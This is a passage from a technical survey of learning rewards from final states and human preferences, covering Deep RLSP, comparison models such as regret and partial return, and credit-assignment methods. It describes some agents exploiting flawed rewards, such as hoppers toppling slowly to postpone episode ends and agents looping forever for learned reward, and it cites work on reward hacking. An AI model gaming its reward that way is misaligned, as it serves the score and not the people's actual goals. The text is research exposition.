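Each average comes from only three training runs, so many of the gaps between methods could be due to chance. When the cheetah runs forwards and the methods are given one state, AverageFeatures beats Deep RLSP by 1,875 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3,900. The difference is clearer for backward running, where AverageFeatures leads by about 4,900 points with 10 states and the standard error is roughly 700. With one state, AverageFeatures reaches 93% of the return of the agent given the true reward, compared with 43% for Deep RLSP.

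Deep RLSP's mean return of 303 on the pendulum almost certainly comes from one run that scored about 900 and two that scored almost nothing, because the standard error over the three runs is 299. The figures for 10 and 50 states imply one perfect run and two failures, so extra states did not help. Deep RLSP also needed expert data on this task. A pendulum that moves at random falls over so quickly that the training data for the inverse dynamics model included no balanced ones, and Lindner and colleagues had to add runs by an expert. GAIL solved the pendulum in every run.

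GAIL led on the first version of the hopper task, but its hoppers stood still or toppled slowly, which postponed the end of the episode. Deep RLSP's hoppers jumped and then fell over. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the early ending with a penalty, Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures both scored higher than GAIL.

Waypoints did badly almost everywhere. A likely reason is that it lets the agent choose which of the ten observed states to match. If the agent can score well on one of them without running, it has no need to run, whereas AverageFeatures makes it compromise among all ten.

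### When the shortcut is enough

AverageFeatures suits running because the cheetah's speed is part of every state and more speed is better. A balanced pendulum's angle and speed are both close to zero, so the method may have little to amplify. This is a guess, because nobody knows what the learned features measure, but the method shows the same weakness in the gridworlds from the original RLSP experiments, where the features have known meanings.

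In the room with the vase, one feature counts broken vases. The count was zero, so AverageFeatures gave the feature a weight of zero, and the robot broke the vase. Lindner and colleagues call this a quirk of the encoding, because a feature that counted unbroken vases would probably have worked. That is true, but someone would have to know in advance which of the two to count.

In the battery world, AverageFeatures learned to value having batteries and would not use the last one, because it could not take into account that Alice started with two. AverageFeatures also failed to protect the toy train. In the apple world, it picked apples but stayed away from the furthest tree, because it had learned to value the spot where Alice was standing when the robot arrived. Deep RLSP, given the same ready-made features, behaved correctly in each of these worlds.

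AverageFeatures cannot distinguish what Alice worked for from what happened to be there. If the vase was dusty, the method would reward dust. This does no harm with a running cheetah, because an agent trained to run has arranged nearly everything about its body for running, while Alice has arranged much less of her living room.

The simpler methods also failed on more complicated movements. Lindner and colleagues used a program that discovers varied skills without any reward, and chose two of the skills it found. In one, the cheetah edged forward while balanced on its front leg, and in the other it made big leaps. The agents trained with AverageFeatures and Waypoints resembled neither. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one state, though its cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. A single mid-air state gives little information about leaping, and the cheetah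 trained on one state hopped erratically. It made slightly bigger jumps with 10 states and came relatively close to the original with 50.

The evidence on skills is weaker than the evidence in the table, because balancing has no true reward and Lindner and colleagues judged the results by watching videos. They tried to score the copies by training a classifier to distinguish each one from the original, but even copies that visibly failed scored fairly well.

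A more serious problem is that the good balancing came from the policy Deep RLSP trained, not from the reward it inferred. When Lindner and colleagues trained the cheetah thoroughly on that reward, it tended to fall over or do forward flips. They think more policy training in each round would narrow the gap, but they could not test this fully. In their experiments the "person" and the robot had the same body, so copying the policy was enough. A household robot on wheels cannot copy Alice's policy, so it needs her reward function, which was the less reliable of the two outputs.

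For a preference about something present in every state, like speed, AverageFeatures is worth trying before anything more elaborate. It takes little extra work once the features exist, and a method that simulates the past should outperform it to justify the added computation. For preferences about what someone avoided, used up or changed, the gridworld results suggest that AverageFeatures can go wrong even when the features are perfect.

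### Ten steps back

The backward simulations in these results went back at most 10 steps, which is half a second for the cheetah. Runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results. Lindner and colleagues looked at the simulated pasts and found them reasonable for about 10 steps, after which they deteriorated because each prediction starts from the errors of the one before. If the error grew by 20% per step, it would be about 6 times as large after 10 steps and 237 times as large after 30. They suspect that the short horizon is also why the balancing cheetah falls over, since half a second of history doesn't show it how to stay up for longer.

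Half a second of past behaviour may be enough to explain a pose, but not a tidy kitchen, which might reflect an hour's work or years of habit. The training data would be a problem there too. If random movement never balances a pendulum, it will not sort a cutlery drawer either, so the inverse dynamics model could not infer what usually comes before a sorted drawer.

Images would make the problem harder, because a sharp photograph lacks the joint velocities that these states contained. A blurred photograph has some information about motion. *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025) describes a model that takes one blurred image and generates video of the exposure, plus three frames before and three after. The blur gave strong cues to those outer frames, although accuracy fell for them. But at 240 frames per second, three frames cover only about a hundredth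 of a second. Averaging frames also produces the same blur if their order is reversed, so the blur on its own can show how fast a cheetah is moving but not which way.

For environments that the robot sees only in part, Lindner and colleagues suggest a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM). This is a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how an environment will change, and it has a memory. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, it represents the situation in two parts. One part, h, summarises the history. The other, z, is a random variable that stands for what remains uncertain about the present, and the model estimates it from both the history and the current image:

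hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, imageₜ)

After a few frames, h can encode how fast the cheetah is moving, or that a now-closed cupboard contains a vase. Lindner and colleagues propose treating h and z together as the state, running the forward and backward simulations on that state, and applying the reward weights directly to the numbers in it.

However, h depends on earlier images, so a robot that arrives at the end with only one image would have to guess the history before it could start simulating. An RSSM would therefore help most when the robot has already watched part of the trajectory.

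Lindner and colleagues tried an RSSM on their MuJoCo tasks, but the models available to them were too brittle. Deep RLSP found rewards and policies that worked in the learned model and failed in the real simulator. The same thing happened when they replaced the simulator with a simpler learned model of the forward dynamics. In a plain-language account of the work, they say their approach is unlikely to work for much bigger environments or real robots, but they hoped that progress in world models would carry over to it.

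### Little has followed

World models have improved. Dreamer agents learn by practising inside an RSSM, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the third version of Dreamer as performing strongly on Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, includes a system that put Dreamer on a real robot. But these models predict forwards, and no published work seems to use one to infer preferences from a final state as Deep RLSP does, or to have made Deep RLSP work from images. The nearest attempts each provide part of what this would require.

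Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies*, trained a backward world model on 64 × 64 pixel images of a maze. The model starts from a chosen goal and simulates random actions backwards. The system then joins the simulated steps into a map, finds the shortest routes and trains a policy to follow them. With a single goal, the policy reached it from between 88% and 93% of the 234 positions tested, which were up to 37 steps away. The design may explain why the method works well beyond 10 steps. The model has to choose from a fixed set of codes for each earlier state, so small errors have less chance to build up, and the map lets the system combine many short simulations into a long route. However, someone has to supply the goal, and the images show the whole maze from above. Höftmann and colleagues note that models which simulate the past are a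 small part of the literature.

A backward model can also produce something people can read. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained one on recorded experience in reverse order and added it to Dreamer to explain an agent's mistakes. When the agent failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen, the model generated a picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. In a study with 70 people, the pictures significantly improved participants' understanding of the agent. The same kind of picture might let Alice check an imagined past, which would be far easier for her than checking 30 unnamed weights.

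Other recent systems use backward prediction for narrower purposes. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a world model for robot control, learns to predict backwards during training because this improves its internal representation, then plans without the backward model. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) reconstructs what a person has just done in a scene from colour, ultraviolet and thermal images taken afterwards. It does not infer why the person did it, but extra sensors are a sensible way to find traces that an ordinary camera misses.

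Later work has made more use of the averaging idea. *Forward-backward representations* are features that an agent learns, without any reward, from which states tend to lead to which others. *P-BFM* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, turns a reward function into a task by multiplying each state's features by its reward and averaging over many states. If the observed states all get the same reward and every other state gets none, the result is proportional to the average of the observed states' features. This is essentially the AverageFeatures rule, but with features that capture some of the dynamics the original features lacked. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that such agents can be instructed with a goal state or a single demonstration, although earlier versions had worked only on toy problems and fairly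 simple movement. Better features would not solve the dusty vase problem, because an agent that aims for an observed state tries to reproduce everything in it, including the dust.

If someone has recorded all of Alice's behaviour, the robot doesn't need to infer it. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) trains an agent to accumulate the same features as a demonstrator. It can learn from one demonstration without knowing which actions the demonstrator took, but it needs the states along the way, whereas Deep RLSP has only the final state and half a second of inferred behaviour leading up to it.

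## What a comparison between two trajectories measures

A person can watch two stretches of recorded behaviour and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues used 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, to teach the one-legged hopper to do backflips. The hopper is upright before and after each flip, so a picture of the final state would reveal almost nothing about what the person was teaching.

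### From choices to a reward function

The method learns a reward function that scores each step of a clip. The sum of these scores is the clip's *partial return*, so called because the clip is only part of a trajectory. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the partial returns of the two clips, the Boltzmann rule from Alice's walk gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

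Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

The reward function is a neural network, and training adjusts it to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A prediction of 95% adds 0.05 to the loss if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

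Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward network disagree.
3. The reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

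The loop has to keep running because the agent's behaviour changes and takes it into situations the early comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so its rallies were extremely long. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with the full loop and 700 comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward.

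### When the clip stops before the task does

The formula assumes that people add up what happens inside the clip and ignore what would happen next. Suppose a robot is heading for a door and loses 1 point at every step, even when it waits. Clips A and B both start four steps from the door and last three steps. In clip A, the robot walks straight towards the door and ends one step away. In clip B, it steps back, returns and waits, so it ends four steps away. The robot loses 3 points in each clip, so partial return predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If people also count the steps remaining to the door, the robot loses 4 points in A and 7 in B, and the prediction rises to σ(3), or about 95%.

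Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a more extreme example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that avoids such a crash but gets scraped. Partial return favours the first clip, even though its car is about to crash.

They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best behaviour would collect from state s onwards. In a world without chance,

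regret = V\*(start) − [reward inside the segment + V\*(end)]

and P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁). Clip A has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0, because the robot wasted nothing. Clip B has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 4) = 3.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the *bootstrapped return* instead:

bootstrapped return = reward inside the segment + V(end)

V is whatever the person expects to come next, and that expectation may be wrong. If the person expects the robot to walk straight to the door from now on, A scores −4 and B scores −7.

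Regret and bootstrapped return make different predictions when the clips have different starting points. In clip C, the robot starts seven steps from the door and walks straight towards it for three steps, so it ends four steps away, as in clip B.

| Model | Chance of preferring A to B | Chance of preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Regret | 95% | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return | 95% | 95% |

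The robots in clips A and C both behaved perfectly, but the one in A is closer to the door. Someone asked which clip is better could reasonably judge by the robot's behaviour or by its distance from the door.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Regret is then the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Because regret uses expected return, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return and bootstrapped return both favour the trajectory with the winning ticket.

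In a deterministic environment, all three models agree if the clips start in the same state and either end in the same state or both run until the task is over. If the clips start in the same state but end in different states, regret and bootstrapped return still agree, provided the person's expectations match the best possible behaviour.

Alice's two routes to the door meet these conditions, so only the paths can affect the comparison, and every model predicts the same 90% preference for the bare floor. Because both routes end in the same place, the final state is uninformative, but the comparison between the paths is easier to interpret.

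### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if infinitely many comparisons generated by it, covering every possible pair of segments, are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in every state.

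Partial return has no such guarantee. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of both clips in a pair by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the best behaviour can change completely. If the robot's −1 per step becomes +1, it earns the most by never reaching the door. This affects any task that can end early. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason: an ending can reveal the task.

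If people were perfectly consistent, comparing partial returns would also not reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe option gives 0 points, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. Judging by outcomes, a consistent person ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Inconsistent answers help because people contradict themselves more often when two options are close in value. If each segment is a single step, partial return also gives no information about how much to discount later rewards.

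These proofs assume that people follow the model in question, so the guarantee for regret depends on how well that model fits real choices.

### How well the models fit people

To test that fit, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had small effects. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

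The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since a tie adds 0.69 even if the model predicts it perfectly. A separate test supports the idea that people consider more than the reward inside the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

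With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. This comparison favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of clips solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than random driving. But the participants also knew the exact rewards, which helps people recognise good decisions and is rarely possible when the aim is to learn those rewards.

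Choices can also differ from partial return because the official reward leaves out something people care about. In a robotics study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's true return above the video. In comparisons like the one shown in the paper, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers may instead have been thinking ahead, and choices alone cannot always distinguish the two explanations.

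### Mistaking a good move for something people want

Most systems assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what such a system learns if people are really judging by regret. It learns an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available:

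A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

In the door example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the door, −1 for waiting and −2 for a step away. The true reward is −1 in all three cases.

An agent that treats these scores as rewards can still behave optimally. The highest return from any state is zero, and the agent gets it by always taking the best action. It also learns faster, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest this is why methods based on partial return work so well despite fitting human choices poorly.

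The trouble comes from errors in the estimate, especially the constant that the comparisons cannot determine. If the learned scores around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can earn more by repeating the loop forever than by finishing its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should keep going. In 1,080 runs with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the estimate as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total for the highest-scoring loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

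The mistake is worse for someone who wants to read the preference than for someone who only wants a capable agent. Alice just wants to arrive soon, but the line "−2 for a step away from the door" makes it look as if she dislikes walking in that direction. The line also becomes wrong as soon as the destination changes.

Knox and colleagues also apply this interpretation to chatbots. The usual method trains a chatbot to maximise the immediate score of each answer, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This makes sense if the learned score is an advantage, but is hard to justify if it is a reward.

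### Separating goals from beliefs

A person can judge regret correctly only if they know the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly on a grid. A person may wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefer a clip in which it moves left. A system that assumes the person's preferences reflect regret, and has a correct model of the grid, would infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

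The bootstrapped-return model avoids this by learning the reward r and the expectation V as separate functions. A state in the middle of a clip contributes only its reward, while the same state at the end contributes only the person's expectation of what follows. With enough varied clips, the system can separate the two, and the mistaken belief ends up in V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the recovered reward then ranks long-run outcomes as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that people expect the effects of a clip to fade eventually, which is more plausible for a walk across a room than for a broken vase.

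Marklund and Van Roy tested the model on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The system recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for an entire Atari game. Marklund and Van Roy had made their test harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same state. When they made all the clips end in the same state, the expectations cancelled out and learning was faster, especially when they were large compared with the rewards.

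The simulated people followed the bootstrapped-return model by design, so the experiment does not show that real people do. If people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover their goals. Marklund and Van Roy support the idea that people anticipate future rewards by citing Christiano and colleagues, who found that the learned reward functions gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But that finding came from runs in which a program compared clips using only the reward inside each one, so it is weak evidence about people.

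The distinction between goals and beliefs still matters for anyone who plans to read the result. Chess players often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses their queen, but only because they expect the capture to help them win. A reward for capturing queens would treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this kind of error using the same model of choice. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, on the grounds that viewers can extrapolate from a clip without knowing exactly how the environment works.

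### Changing what people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the model that the algorithm assumes, rather than fit a better model to people. In the delivery game, they changed what people saw, what people learned beforehand or how the question was worded. In a version with random teleports, they also tried to steer people towards the *change in expected return*, which is the reward inside the clip plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). Unlike regret, this measure gives credit for good luck.

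| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching people to work out the score | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
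| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Rewording it in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people the scores worked for both models, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance, so it is only a proof of concept. Training people is more practical, but it backfired for partial return in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems described above. Regret training did not carry over to a new game, probably because calculating regret tired people. Yet untrained people in that experiment followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

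The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, but it significantly moved them towards regret. Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but groups of nine or ten people are too small to establish which wording is best. Anyone who reuses a set of comparisons should at least find out what the raters were asked.

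### Short clips or whole trajectories

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. The system has to work out which steps led to the choice, and there are only a few candidates in two short clips but perhaps thousands in two whole trajectories. Short clips are also quick to judge. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per pair, and the team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

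Clips can be too short, however. Christiano and colleagues found single frames much less useful than clips, and people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to rise in proportion to clip length.

Whole trajectories show the consequences that viewers of a short clip have to imagine. If two whole trajectories start in the same state and chance plays no part, it also makes no difference which of the three models is used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated judgements of whole trajectories partly because judgements of segments simulated from partial return would not match how people choose. The paper acknowledges that this makes it harder to work out which steps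 mattered.

The best pairs for learning how someone wants a thing done are probably short clips that start and end in the same states, such as two ways of crossing a room. The person comparing them has few steps to consider and doesn't have to imagine different consequences after the clips end. A simulator that can return to any chosen state could produce such pairs easily, but they will be rare in ordinary recordings. People would also have to compare some trajectories that end differently, because pairs with the same ending don't show how much someone values the goal, as with the two paths around the rug.

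## Finding the moments that decided a judgement

Suppose a robot crosses the hall in ten steps and Alice gives the whole trajectory a score of 1. At step 4 the robot slowed down to pass her, and the other nine steps were ordinary. If an ordinary step earns x and the slow step earns y, her score tells the robot only that

9x + y = 1

Alice's first score is consistent with giving all the credit to the slow step (x = 0, y = 1) and with giving 0.1 to every step. The robot then crosses again in ten ordinary steps, without slowing down, and Alice gives it 0. This rules out the even split, which would have predicted another 1. Since 10x = 0, ordinary steps are worth nothing, so the slow step must account for the whole point in the first crossing.

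*Credit assignment* means working out which steps of a trajectory led to its overall judgement. The robot could do this from the second crossing only because it differed from the first in one respect. If the robot had also kept to the other side of the hall, Alice might have been objecting to that. If she had only said she preferred the first crossing, the robot would know that y is greater than x, but not that ordinary steps are worth nothing.

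A reward function trained on too few judgements still has to assign a reward to every step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point out that most systems fit the reward function to totals over whole segments, then use it to score single steps, although those scores were never checked in training. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the result for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat across the segment, while the true rewards varied a great deal. Once the preferred segment's total is well above the other's, the loss is already low, so further training does little to correct the rewards for individual steps.

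In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) keep all the explanations that fit by maintaining a probability distribution over step-by-step rewards instead of choosing one. Most later methods add an assumption about which steps matter, and their results depend on whether that assumption suits the preference.

### When the order of events matters

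Suppose that reaching a door counts only if the robot has already picked up a key, and that the reward function takes only the robot's position as input. A robot that visits the key and then the door scores 1, while one that passes through the same positions in the opposite order scores 0. A sum of separate rewards for each position gives both robots the same total, so it cannot fit both scores. Its best prediction is 0.5 for each robot.

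This is a *non-Markovian reward*, which depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. Adding "has the key" to the state would make the reward Markovian, but someone would have to know that the key matters.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, have the model learn what to remember. *Multiple instance learning* is a branch of machine learning in which the training labels belong to bags of items and the items themselves have none. Here the bag is a trajectory, its label is a numerical score, and the items are the steps. A memory h carries information from one step to the next:

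hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

score = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

Training adjusts the memory rule δ and the reward function R together to reduce the squared error in the predicted scores. Both are parts of an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory. Early and colleagues limited this memory to two numbers so that they could plot it.

In their Key task, an agent moves around a square room for 100 steps and earns a point for each step in a treasure zone if it has already been through a key zone. They trained four models on trajectories of random movement, which were scored by a program with access to the true reward. The table gives the mean squared errors.

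| Model | Error in the total score | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total directly | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each step's reward | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step also passed directly to the reward function | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model predicts totals as well as any other, but the step rewards derived from its predictions are hardly better than those of the model without memory. A good fit to the scores is therefore weak evidence that the model found the right steps.

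Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the memory, so they could tell whether they had the key. The last model in the table gave the best results of the three LSTMs across the Key task and four others. Agents that received the true reward but no memory did poorly.

Early and colleagues ran the model on hand-made trajectories to see what it had learned. It handled several correctly, including one in which the agent visited the treasure too early, then fetched the key and came back. In another, the agent went straight to the treasure and stayed there without ever getting the key. After a while, the model's memory drifted into the region that normally meant "has the key", and the model started giving reward. Early and colleagues suspect the training data, which probably contained very few long stays at the treasure without the key. As with Alice's hall,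 little in the data separated having the key from spending a long time near the treasure.

These scores all came from a program, but people rarely give exact numerical scores. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested an LSTM of this kind on real human comparisons. In two large mazes, agents trained on its rewards scored 14 and 0, compared with 24 and 6 for a reward function without memory. On four walking and hopping datasets, the LSTM did better, averaging 71 against 62. Memory lets a model represent preferences that depend on order, but the model still has to learn them from the data, and a comparison contains much less information than a score.

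Kim and colleagues' own model replaces the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It gives each step a reward that depends on everything up to that point and a weight that depends on the whole segment. It scored 42 and 20 in the large mazes, and averaged 84 on the walking and hopping data. The agent trains on the rewards without the weights, so although the weights seem to show which moments mattered, they don't show what the agent will try to maximise.

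### Learning importance together with reward

If only a few moments decide most judgements, a learning system can look for the explanation that uses the fewest. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, build this into the training objective. A network assigns each state an importance weight, which multiplies the state's reward. Training minimises

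loss = preference loss + λ₁ × Σ |wₜ| + λ₂ × Σ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)²

The first penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they help explain a choice. The second keeps neighbouring weights similar, because an important event usually lasts for several frames. Zhang and Kashima phased the penalties in because applying them at full strength from the start drove nearly all the weights to zero.

The researchers used 5,000 simulated comparisons for each of 17 datasets from Atari games and simulated robots. To check the highlighted moments, they took the highest-weighted state from each of 60 stretches of BeamRider, a game about shooting down enemy spacecraft. They judged 45 of the 60 states to be important, most often because the player's ship had just been destroyed. Of the other 15, ten showed the ship in open space and five showed only a flickering screen. The screen also flickers when a ship explodes,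 so training on the comparisons did little to make the network distinguish other flickers from explosions. The 75% rate is hard to interpret because the researchers did the judging themselves and did not report how many randomly chosen states would have been judged important.

Their second test removed the highest-weighted steps from expert demonstrations and trained an agent to imitate the rest. Removing 10% of the data this way significantly hurt performance on three of four robot tasks. Removing 40% at random did no harm on those three and lowered performance by about 10% on the fourth.

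That is a large difference, but part of it may come from the smoothness penalty. The highest-weighted steps tend to be neighbours, so removing them leaves gaps, whereas random removal usually leaves a nearly identical step close by. The test also measures which steps an imitator needs, which may not be the ones a person cares about. For example, a robot learning by imitation needs the steps that show how to get through a doorway, but Alice may only care that it doesn't slam the door.

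Searching for a few decisive moments does little harm to performance when the approach suits the task. Agents trained on rewards learned this way did better than those trained with the standard method on nine of the 17 datasets, and noticeably worse on four. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the assumption that a few moments decide a judgement may not hold when the true reward is spread over most steps. A preference for a smooth walk, for example, depends on the whole walk.

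### Steps that predict what follows

*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) introduces *Hindsight PRIOR*, a method that uses a world model to estimate how important each step is. The model is a transformer trained on the agent's experience. Its *attention weights* set how much each earlier step contributes to its prediction of the next state. Verma and Metcalf average these weights over the network's layers and treat the result, αₜ, as the importance of step t.

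The reward function then has two objectives. It must predict the comparisons, as usual, and it must also share out the segment's total in proportion to importance:

target for step t = αₜ × predicted return

loss = preference loss + λ × average of (reward − target)²

If a three-step segment has a predicted return of 6 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the targets are 3, 1.8 and 1.2.

On six robot-arm tasks, agents trained with Hindsight PRIOR averaged 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, measured over the course of training. PEBBLE, the standard method on which Hindsight PRIOR builds, reached 56%. On three walking and running tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached 59% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE reached 48%. In a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the comparisons reversed still beat PEBBLE with none reversed.

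Sharing the total equally among the steps gave results close to PEBBLE's, so the choice of steps seems to matter. However, part of the gain probably comes simply from adding knowledge of the dynamics. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a reward function to predict the next state but gave no step extra weight. On three walking and running tasks, 50 comparisons with this training were as effective as 500 without it. Verma and Metcalf tested a different way of adding knowledge of the dynamics and found that it explained some but not all of their improvement.

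The evidence that the highlighted steps are the right ones is a handful of examples. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the attention falls on the point where the character jumps from a platform towards a rope. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes the same states are important to people and in the world model. The experiments cannot test this assumption, because the comparisons came from a program that added up the true rewards and did not single out any moments.

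Alice's carpet shows how the assumption can fail. The robot turns a corner at step 2 and walks across the carpet at step 6. The turn helps to predict where the robot ends up. Crossing the carpet changes nothing afterwards, so a good world model need not give step 6 any weight, but Alice minds step 6. Anything that leaves no trace in the final state doesn't help to predict it, so the method helps least with the preferences that a final state cannot reveal. A precursor, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), notes that this kind of attention correlates with how often states occur together, which is even further from what people want.

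A broken vase causes a different problem. It affects what follows, so it may well receive a large weight. But attention weights are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the segment's predicted return. If the robot breaks the vase during an otherwise excellent delivery with a predicted return of 6, and the breakage has a weight of 0.5, its target is +3. The preference loss lowers the reward for breaking the vase, and enough comparisons with segments where the vase stays intact should correct the error, but the added objective slows learning here.

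### Steps that resemble an expert's

Gao and colleagues use a demonstration to decide where the credit should go. For every step in a labelled segment, their method, search-based preference weighting, finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between them. The weights fall off exponentially with distance:

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−d/τ)

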